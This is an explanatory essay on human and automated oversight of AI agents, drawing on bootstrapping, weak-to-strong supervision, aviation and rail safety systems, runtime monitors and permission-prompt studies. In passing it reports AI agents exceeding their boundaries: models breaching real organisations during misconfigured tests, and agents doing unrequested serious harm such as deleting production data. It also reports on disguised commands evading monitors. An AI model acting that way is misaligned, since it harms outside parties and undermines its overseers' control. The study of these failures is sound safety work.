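Bootstrapping removes inconsistency but leaves G unchanged. If a developer wrongly treats every server with "test" in its name as safe, the formula gives the name the same weight, even on days when the developer would have looked more closely. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model built from several judges also copies any misconception they share. If the weights are so bad that G is negative, consistency makes the predictions worse. With G = −0.2 and the other values as before, the developer's correlation with the damage is −0.10 and the formula's is −0.14.

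The formula also leaves out any fact that is not among its cues. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would still rely on that prediction. Similarly, a developer might know that a colleague is halfway through moving a database, a fact that no list of cues for shell commands would include.

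Karelaia and Hogarth's figures suggest that judges do have knowledge that the weighted sums miss. C, which captures this knowledge, averaged 0.13 when judges gathered the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. It was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. But people also see exceptions where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, their mistaken departures outnumber the correct ones.

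All of these studies could score both the person and the model against outcomes. Goldberg proposed his method for settings without outcomes, and argued that if models outperform people where researchers can check, they probably do so elsewhere too. That is plausible for consistency, which anyone can measure by giving a reviewer the same case twice. But nobody can measure G, the match between a reviewer's policy and the outcomes, without outcome data, and consistency is a poor substitute. Among Goldberg's clinicians, R_s, the measure of consistency, had no relation to accuracy. Agreement with the group did not reliably identify the best judge either. An organisation without outcomes can therefore make a reviewer's policy consistent, but it cannot tell from the ratings alone whose policy to copy.

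### Training a model on a weaker supervisor's labels

AI developers do something similar on a larger scale when they train a model on labels from people or other models. Unlike Goldberg's formulas, the model has already learned a great deal from other data, so it may do better than its supervisor for reasons beyond consistency.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To measure the result, they used the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

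(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers changed the training to favour confident answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor. It recovered much less when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The stronger models also tended to pick up the supervisor's mistakes as training went on. All of these models are now several generations old.

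The student can ignore a supervisor's random mistakes, much as a weighted sum does, but it can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that students gained more from a weaker supervisor when the two tended to make different mistakes. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, developers will have fewer supervisors whose mistakes differ usefully from the student's. In both studies, the researchers knew that the student had improved because they had the correct answers.

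### Which rules code can settle

An organisation can also write its policy as explicit rules instead of having a tool imitate human judgement. Someone first has to decide which rules a program can check. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the disclosure was on time by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. A program that passed every disclosure that mentioned a conflict would certify compliance without anyone having assessed materiality.

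In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can tell which conditions code can settle. The 832 conditions came from sources that included the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, and the rules of a working credit agent. Four models from three companies agreed almost perfectly on the obvious cases, but not on 231 conditions from regulatory texts. GPT-4o classified 41 of these as conditions code could settle, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. The reference labels, which another language model had assigned, put the number at 153. A person who sorted 53 whole FINRA rules found that code could settle only 20.

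The credit agent had 73 conditions, and here all four models tended to overestimate what code could check. They unanimously classified 41 conditions as checkable, but seven of those were not. One of the agent's rules forbids it to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent fills it in, so the program would only confirm the agent's own account of what it did.

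Rhodes first tried to weed out such cases by writing a program for each condition and keeping the program if its verdicts matched those of a reference model. This selected for programs that kept agreeing with the reference model on new cases, but the share of conditions that code could really settle showed no steady trend. As with Goldberg's clinicians, consistency did not indicate correctness, since a program that shared the reference model's mistakes would also match its verdicts.

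The replacement test accepts a program only if the program reads data that the agent cannot alter, gives a different result when the relevant data change, and gives the same result when someone rewords the record. It does not ask a model for its opinion. In a trial on 36 synthetic records, the test accepted programs for 20 of the 73 conditions, and three of the 20 were mistakes. Its error rate was slightly lower than that of unanimity, but it covered half as many conditions. Rhodes also concedes that a program can pass while checking only part of a condition. For example, one of the agent's obligations has three clauses, and the program written for it covers only one.

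### Auditing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

Explicit rules let an expert review a policy once instead of every case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) explores this for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Coordinators normally offer a kidney to compatible patients in order of priority. If they expect it to deteriorate before anyone accepts it, they may offer it out of order, which can save the kidney but passes over patients with higher priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 went unused.

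Pollack and colleagues used the records of about 100,000 kidneys to derive rules that predict whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. A typical rule combines a few measurements, such as an overall quality score and the amount of scarring. The system recommends departing from the normal order if the chance of early acceptance is below two thirds. This cut-off reflects a human value judgement that leaving a kidney at risk of waste is twice as serious as departing from the order unnecessarily. In general, if an unnecessary departure is β times as serious as leaving a kidney at risk of waste, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + β), and here β is 0.5.

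The system checks each kidney against two sets of rules. A rule counts only if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the cut-off, and the system defers the case if neither set gives a confident enough result or the two disagree. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the system decided 20,181 using 113 rules and deferred the other 1,393. Pollack and colleagues propose that clinicians audit the 113 rules instead of every kidney. As a trial, they had an AI agent do the audit by comparing the rules with published research. It provisionally kept 62, referred 43 to physicians, and suggested reversing eight.

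Six of those eight concern acute kidney injury. One rule sends a kidney out of sequence when its quality score is good but the donor's creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function, is very high, unless the donor died from lack of oxygen. The agent cited recent studies in which selected kidneys with such injuries did not fare worse after transplant. If the agent is right, the rule preserves a caution that the evidence no longer supports. That caution was harder to question when it was spread across thousands of separate refusals. But no clinician has confirmed the agent's verdicts, so the six may not be real mistakes.

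Each decision also has larger consequences when a clinician audits rules instead of judging individual kidneys. The 113 rules cover an average of at least 179 test kidneys each, so a clinician who wrongly approves one rule may repeat the mistake many times. The clinician also cannot notice anything unusual about a particular donor, because a rule contains only what its designers chose to measure.

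The rules are also less certain than their 93.5% coverage suggests. When both sets supported the same recommendation, it matched the historical result for 85% of kidneys. When only one set was confident, which happened for 3,060 kidneys, the recommendation matched for about 58%, though the cut-off was chosen to allow some errors of one kind in order to avoid others. A match means only that the rule correctly predicted whether a patient would accept the kidney early, as Pollack and colleagues did not predict how well the transplant would work.

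### A label that anyone can recompute

The same approach can apply to training AI models. Developers often train a model on preference labels, which record the better of two responses to a request. The person or model that chooses the label usually doesn't record the steps that led to it. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, break the decision into parts. A language model fills in a form about the request and each response, including the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the form into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response is labelled better.

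Under one rule, for example, a refusal is justified if the topic is sensitive and the request is for a method or a set of steps. Under another, a refusal is unjustified if the topic is harmless. The ranking places a justified refusal above harmful compliance and an unjustified refusal below helpful compliance, so readers can see the values behind the policy and where someone might object.

Lyu and Rahmani used logic-checking software to prove that no two of these rules can give the same response conflicting verdicts. No rule covers 476 of the 5,120 possible ways to fill in the form, and in those cases the system gives no verdict. They also recomputed all 465 labels in their training set from the stored forms, without running the language model again.

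None of this shows that the model's completed forms are correct. When Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers about requests with those of six human raters, the model had wrongly classified requests as asking for step-by-step instructions in 43 of 182 cases. On a sensitive topic, that error alone can make the rules call for refusing a harmless question. For eight of the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, the model refused or offered a message of support instead of completing the form. The raters did not assess the model's answers about the responses, or the final labels.

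Lyu and Rahmani also had the same language model judge the responses directly, with the rules described in plain English. This produced a preference on 443 pairs and reversed the rule-based label on 93 of them, about one in five. An auditor can trace a rule-based label to the rule that applied and the answers on the form that triggered it. But someone still has to read the request and both responses to find out which of the two labels is right.

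## Tools that act without asking a human

Some safety tools apply a rule and act on the result at once, without anyone's approval. Engineers build them for dangers that develop faster than a person can respond, or for when the person in charge has stopped responding. Fighter aircraft and trains both carry such tools, and both have accident records from before and after engineers fitted the tools.

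### An automatic pull-up, step by step

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can make a pilot faint, and a pilot in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It takes control when a crash is imminent and returns it to the pilot afterwards.

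The system predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an account by one of the system's developers. If the path leads to a collision, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.

That last instant is a matter of physics. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle γ, and pulls up at *n* times gravity *g*, the height it loses during the pull-up is roughly

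*v*² × (1 − cos γ) / (*g* × (*n* − 1)).

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 213 metres of height in a 5g pull-up, and nearly 800 if the dive is at 60 degrees. In the shallower dive, it loses another 125 metres for each second the pull-up is delayed, so a pilot who took two seconds to read and approve a prompt would lose more height before the pull-up than during it.

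The designers also had to decide when a pull-up would be too early. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flights in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers used these flights to set a "nuisance budget", the time within which the system has to act. It starts when pilots no longer consider a pull-up premature and ends at the last moment when one can still clear the ground.

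Test pilots also helped decide how far a pilot may interfere with a pull-up. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes an engineer on the programme who saw an aircraft lose hundreds of feet because the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds. The developers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the manoeuvre. The pilot can still pull up harder, or deactivate the system with a switch on the control stick.

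### Pilots saved and pull-ups nobody needed

According to Edwards Air Force Base, 34 Air Force F-16s flew into the ground while under control from 1992 to 2004, killing 24 people. Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company's Israeli subsidiary gave the same count when it announced a sale to Israel.

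Calling an event a "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science describes two pilots who fainted over a Nevada training range. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet for one and 4,000 feet for the other, and both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to finish it. A system that waited for the pilot's approval could not have saved either of them, because both were unconscious when it needed to act.

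According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as the share of historical accidents that the designers meant it to prevent, so the figure is a design target, not a success rate in service. The public count of saves also comes without a count of unnecessary pull-ups. Air Force Reserve Command reports that testers have continued to work on fixes for problems found in the field.

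Avoiding false alarms nevertheless shaped the whole design. Lyons and colleagues list three ranked principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision is the system's purpose, yet it comes last, which implies that the designers would accept some crashes to avoid interrupting pilots who were in no danger. This makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose an earlier trigger raised the share of crashes prevented from 95% to 99%, but annoyed pilots so much that they flew a tenth of their hours with the system off. If crashes were equally likely in those hours, the share prevented would fall to about 89%. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

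### Braking a train at a red signal

British trains have long carried a warning system that sounds a horn as the driver approaches a yellow or red signal. If the driver acknowledges the horn, the train carries on. At Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, a driver acknowledged the warning, passed a red signal and hit an express train. The collision killed 31 people. Lord Cullen examined it in *The Ladbroke Grove Rail Inquiry* (2001).

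The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the railway finished installing at the end of 2003, brakes a train without any action by the driver. Equipment at the signal triggers the brakes if a train passes it at red. Further back, a pair of transmitters between the rails checks the train's speed. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. If the transmitters are 15 metres apart and the timer runs for one second, any train travelling faster than 15 metres a second, or about 34 miles an hour, will trigger the brakes. Freight trains take longer to stop, so their timers run longer and the brakes come on at a lower speed.

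| Step | Auto GCAS | TPWS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensed state | Position, speed and attitude, compared with a terrain map | Time taken between two transmitters, or passing a red signal |
| Safe limit | Last point at which a 5g pull-up clears the ground | Speed from which the train can stop in the distance allowed |
| Trigger | The predicted recovery only just clears the terrain | The train arrives too soon, or passes the signal |
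| Action | Wings level, 5g pull-up | Emergency braking |
| Return of control | Once the aircraft is clear | After about a minute, when the driver has contacted the signaller |

From 1989 to 1999, at least seven collisions on Britain's main lines happened after a train passed a red signal, and they killed at least 55 people. After the Ladbroke Grove crash in 1999, no passenger died in such a collision for 25 years. The automatic braking system TPWS accounts for only part of the improvement, because the railway also improved driver training and replaced older carriages that crumpled easily. But drivers still pass red signals a few hundred times a year, so the improvement did not come from eliminating their mistakes. TPWS also brakes some trains whose drivers would have stopped in time, because it measures speed and can't detect whether the driver is about to brake.

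The long run without a death ended in October 2024 at Talerddig in Wales, on a line whose more advanced system supervises speed continuously. A train overran its stopping point and hit another, and one passenger died. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the wheels had slid and that the hoses meant to spray sand on the rails for grip were blocked. A tool can command the brakes in time and still fail if its designers' assumption about braking is wrong.

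### Why these tools can beat their operators

Both tools have a much narrower task than the pilot or train driver, and neither is better at flying or driving overall. They detect danger from quantities that instruments can measure, such as height, speed or distance. The safe response is also known in advance. Pulling up is right for almost any aircraft about to hit the ground, and stopping is nearly always safe for a train.

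Auto GCAS is more reliable than the pilot in the cockpit because it applies a judgement made earlier, under better conditions. Engineers and test pilots chose the pull-up threshold over years of flights, and could repeat tests and change their minds. The pilot who needs the pull-up has a second or two and may be unconscious. So the ceiling claim fails for the operator here too, but the tool still depends on the people who set the threshold.

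Most decisions about a coding agent's commands lack these advantages. No instrument like an altimeter measures how close a branch deletion is to disaster, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can itself do damage. An automatic block is much more likely to outperform the developer where there is a measurable limit, such as a cap on spending or a list of servers the agent may contact.

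### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Runtime assurance turns this approach into a general design. In the Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller normally runs the system. If a simple monitor detects danger, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers verify only the monitor and the backup, so they don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe.

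Let *S* be the set of situations from which the backup can still keep the system safe. The monitor allows the complex controller's next command only if the system will still be in *S* at the next check, whatever that command does in the meantime. Otherwise the backup takes over. A system that starts in *S* will therefore still be in *S* at every later check. This holds however bad the complex controller is, as long as the sensors are right, the engineers have worked out *S* correctly and the backup works. Auto GCAS follows the same pattern, with the pilot as the complex controller.

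Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to guard AI in this way because they think testing alone can't establish that it is safe. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate below about one in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. Aviation engineers make up for the limits of testing by understanding their software in detail. If that understanding makes them 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours of successful testing can support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without failure. Nobody understands the inside of a large neural network well enough to start with that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the network as untrusted and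 rest the case for safety on a guard made of conventional software.

Their favourite cases resemble Auto GCAS. A drone under AI control may be safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can check that it does, and ordinary guidance equipment can keep it there. Designers can sometimes change the job to make such a guard possible. For example, an autonomous bus on its own track needs far less sophisticated vision than one in traffic.

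A verified guard can still fail if it relies on AI to detect the danger. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching so often that it never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified rule against hitting pedestrians would have been little use with that information. A simpler guard could brake for any obstacle on its radar without classifying it, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. But it would brake abruptly and sometimes needlessly, and it would not protect against collisions from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between crude guards that engineers can verify and subtler ones that they cannot. Their compromise is to put an AI-based safety system in front of the crude guard,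 like the limitation system in a nuclear plant.

General-purpose agents are even harder to check. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the attempt to align opaque AI models intractable and urge developers to check them from outside instead. But they concede that these checks will often involve more AI, and that correct behaviour is hard to specify for an agent doing office work. Claude Code has both simple guards, in the form of deny rules that match text, and an AI classifier. The case for outside checks is strong where a simple guard exists, but it doesn't show that one exists for most of what agents do.

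### Can a sound verifier hold the boundary?

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for robots and other agents that keep learning after deployment. The monitor checks the effect of each action, such as what it would read, change or spend, and allows the action only if that effect falls within a fixed boundary. The paper argues that if the part that determines effects is sound, the agent's permissions cannot widen "no matter how wrong the agent's learned judgement becomes".

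This argument is logically valid. A sound verifier never passes an action whose effect lies outside the boundary, so if every action has to go through it, no such action can take place, however poor the agent's judgement is. The guarantee depends on whether a sound verifier can exist for the agent in question.

Qin and colleagues tested several monitors on 32 disguised attempts to get round the rules. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let through 75% of them. One that examined the text let through 50%, and one that examined file paths let through 25%. A monitor that traced what each action touched as it ran let none through. Tracing effects would also catch a reworded push command that slips past a text rule.

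A clean result on 32 cases does not prove that a monitor is sound, and Qin and colleagues do not claim that it does. Even if those cases were a random sample of possible attacks, a monitor that missed 9% of attacks would still pass all 32 about one time in twenty. Qin and colleagues state that sound verifiers exist for restricted sets of actions like the one in their test, but that building one for unrestricted actions is an unsolved problem. A fully general verifier is impossible, because Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can correctly predict the effects of every possible program. Qin and colleagues also built the robot system they present as an example, and they tested the tracing monitor separately from it.

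If the verifier is very good but not perfect, the agent's judgement still matters, because the organisation needs an agent that seldom attempts forbidden actions. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one forbidden action in a thousand, at random. An agent that attempts ten forbidden actions has a 1% chance of getting at least one through, while an agent that attempts a thousand has a 63% chance.

In Qin and colleagues' tests, training an agent to respect a boundary did not work as a substitute for enforcing it outside the model. Three small models that had learned an operator's rule became more cautious in general instead of applying the rule to new cases. Two leading models made sensible choices whether or not they had been taught the rule, so the operator was in effect relying on whatever behaviour their developers had instilled. The tests used only 14 scenarios, but they support keeping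 permissions outside the model.

An action can also do harm while staying within the boundary. An agent with permission to delete branches can delete the wrong ones, and a sound verifier will allow it. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing an online service. The agent might open a firewall, expand an account's permissions, restore an older version of the software and export some logs. Together these steps expose private data, even though each may be acceptable alone.

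In He and Yu's design, the agent can only propose changes. A separate program carries them out, and only if it receives a signed certificate that matches current policy and the evidence behind the approval. The more serious the likely consequences, the more checks a proposal must pass. The score for seriousness is a weighted sum:

*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*.

*B* measures how much of the system the change affects, *P* the extra privileges it needs, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* how hard the change is to undo, and *U* the uncertainty of the evidence. Security engineers set the five weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with expert opinion. He and Yu argue that an agent cannot bypass the certificate as long as the infrastructure accepts changes only from the separate program and nobody steals the signing key. But false evidence with a valid signature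 would still get through. The guarantee covers how a change reaches the infrastructure, and the score still depends on the experts' opinions about what counts as serious.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when those earlier judgements are wrong. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It did this without asking the pilots, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

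The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. An early version had also required a high g-force reading before it would act. Boeing dropped that condition when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, and raised the limit on a single tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now repeatedly trigger a powerful response. In October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people.

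Boeing had considered that MCAS might malfunction, but it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure behind the movement, so the test pilots did not face the several simultaneous alarms that the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced. According to the House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

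An independent regulator might have challenged that assumption. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, and the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. The committee found that several Boeing employees with this authority knew about the ten-second response and did not report it to the FAA. One of them had also agreed that Boeing could present MCAS as an addition to an existing function, which avoided closer scrutiny. A panel of international regulators concluded that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across separate teams, so its staff could not easily see how much the system had changed.

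MCAS mostly did what its designers had specified. It failed because they relied on one sensor and on an ideal pilot to correct any error, and because the people checking the design worked for the same company as the designers. The repaired version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Boeing could have made all three changes before the first crash.

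### Test boundaries that reached real organisations

AI testing also depends on earlier decisions. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations dating back to April had let three of its models breach three real organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model tries to break into targets that testers have set up, so safety depends heavily on which targets it is allowed to attack. People set that boundary when they configure the test. If they include an outsider by mistake, a monitor that enforces their configuration perfectly will allow the attack. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people can set a boundary wrongly, but their guarantee, that the agent never exceeds the permissions it was given, still holds in that case. Protection would then have to come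 from the agent, or a person watching the test, recognising that the target is a real organisation and stopping the attack.

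## Approvals, overrides and exceptions

When a case arises that a safety tool's designers did not foresee, a person may still be able to step in. They can approve or refuse a single action, override the tool's decision, or grant an exception that allows a whole class of actions in future. These interventions help only if the person looks closely at the right moment, and a large test with a coding agent suggests that people seldom do.

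### One dangerous prompt per session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because it was only text on the screen. This is a seeded test, which places a case with a known right answer among real ones without telling the people being tested.

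The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Tiredness may not explain the whole drop. Someone who approves everything at speed gets through more prompts than someone who reads each one, so careless testers may have seen a disproportionate share of the late prompts. The early figure is more worrying, because testers approved five in six dangerous commands when they had hardly had time to tire.

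### What the tester adds to the classifier

Anthropic also counted the disagreements between the classifier and the tester. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved and allowed six that the tester refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

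If either the classifier or the testers could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16, but they caught only six. The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on shared difficulty.

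If each command counts as a separate trial, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than one time in a hundred. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If the classifier kept missing the same few commands, the shortfall is weaker evidence of a general pattern.

In this study, adding a person to the classifier stopped about one more of every 175 dangerous commands. Suppose again that one command in a thousand is dangerous. Someone would then have to answer roughly 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command the classifier would have let through.

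Letting the person overrule the classifier would make a much bigger difference, and for the worse. If testers could lift its blocks, and treated a blocked command like any other prompt, a dangerous command would be stopped only when both the classifier and the tester objected. Both objected 137 times, or 13.0%, which is slightly worse than the testers' rate without the classifier. People might take more care over a command that a tool has already marked as dangerous, but the study did not test this. Still, the figures support having some blocks that no answer to a prompt can lift, like Claude Code's hard denies.

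### How far the result reaches

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result favoured a change it wanted to make. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the comparison covers misses but not false blocks.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer who was might catch more of what the classifier misses. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A developer would know what they had meant to allow, which a paid tester in somebody else's code would not. However, the planted commands were meant to be obvious, so spotting them should have taken little knowledge of the project.

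Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. People may review these changes better because the changes are rarer, and because reviewers usually know the system and would have to repair any mistake. But the testers did poorly on early prompts, which suggests that rarity alone won't make someone careful.

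### Approvals and exceptions in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic earlier put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer who faced one harmful command in a thousand would still approve 99.9% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention.

People reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

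The difference fits a distinction that Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, draw between three roles for a person. In the first, a driver using a route planner can only accept or reject the one route it offers. In the second, the driver chooses from several routes, and in the third, the planner consults the driver throughout about where to go and when to stop. They argue that people in the first role are especially prone to fatigue, to trusting the machine too much, and to lacking the courage to call a halt. Someone answering a permission prompt is close to that first role, while someone discussing a plan has more influence. They also find that when person and machine hand work back and forth more often, it is easier to follow how they reached a result but harder to say who was responsible for it.

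Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious from 7 on a ten-point scale, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

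These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because those sessions run longer, they may have flagged more harmless ones, which would lower auto mode's percentage. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work. The difference in the field data is in the same direction as in the experiment, but the field data can't show that auto mode caused it.

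Many users had also turned off some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were as broad as the one for Python commands described earlier. About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

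An exception of this kind does more damage than a single careless approval, because the user never sees another prompt that might make them reconsider. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these exceptions but leaves them in the settings file, so they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People can fail as reviewers for at least two reasons. Approval fatigue sets in when someone has answered so many harmless prompts that they stop paying close attention, and they may not read the next one at all. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, and it can affect even a reviewer who reads the prompt carefully.

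Automation bias affects experts too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS adds that operators sometimes follow a system because they fear the consequences of wrongly overriding it.

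*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) separates two kinds of error that follow from this bias. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. A developer who relies on a classifier mainly risks errors of omission. If the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands, the developer comes to treat any command it doesn't block as approved, including the 11% of dangerous ones it misses.

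*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem grows over time because overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight needs. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. It also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

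This argument comes from a position paper, and much of the evidence on fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. None of those studies tested people who had spent a long time approving shell commands. But a short experiment would miss this kind of loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, and a new session could restore their attention, but not a skill they had stopped practising.

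Showing reviewers fewer prompts, or rotating reviewers as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might relieve fatigue but would do little about automation bias. To reduce that bias, an organisation could ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the machine's output, since people are more likely to agree with a verdict they have already seen.

### When more prompts make a system less safe

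If a reviewer's attention runs out, the number of approval prompts affects safety as much as their content does. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions a coding agent might take. He chose mostly hard cases, including disguised deletions, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model together give each action a risk score. Actions that score above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest run.

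The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they begin to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

At that capacity, the safest policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of dangerous actions through. Sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of dangerous actions through. If Turan leaves out fatigue and only weights a missed dangerous action much more heavily than a needless prompt, the best policy is to send almost everything.

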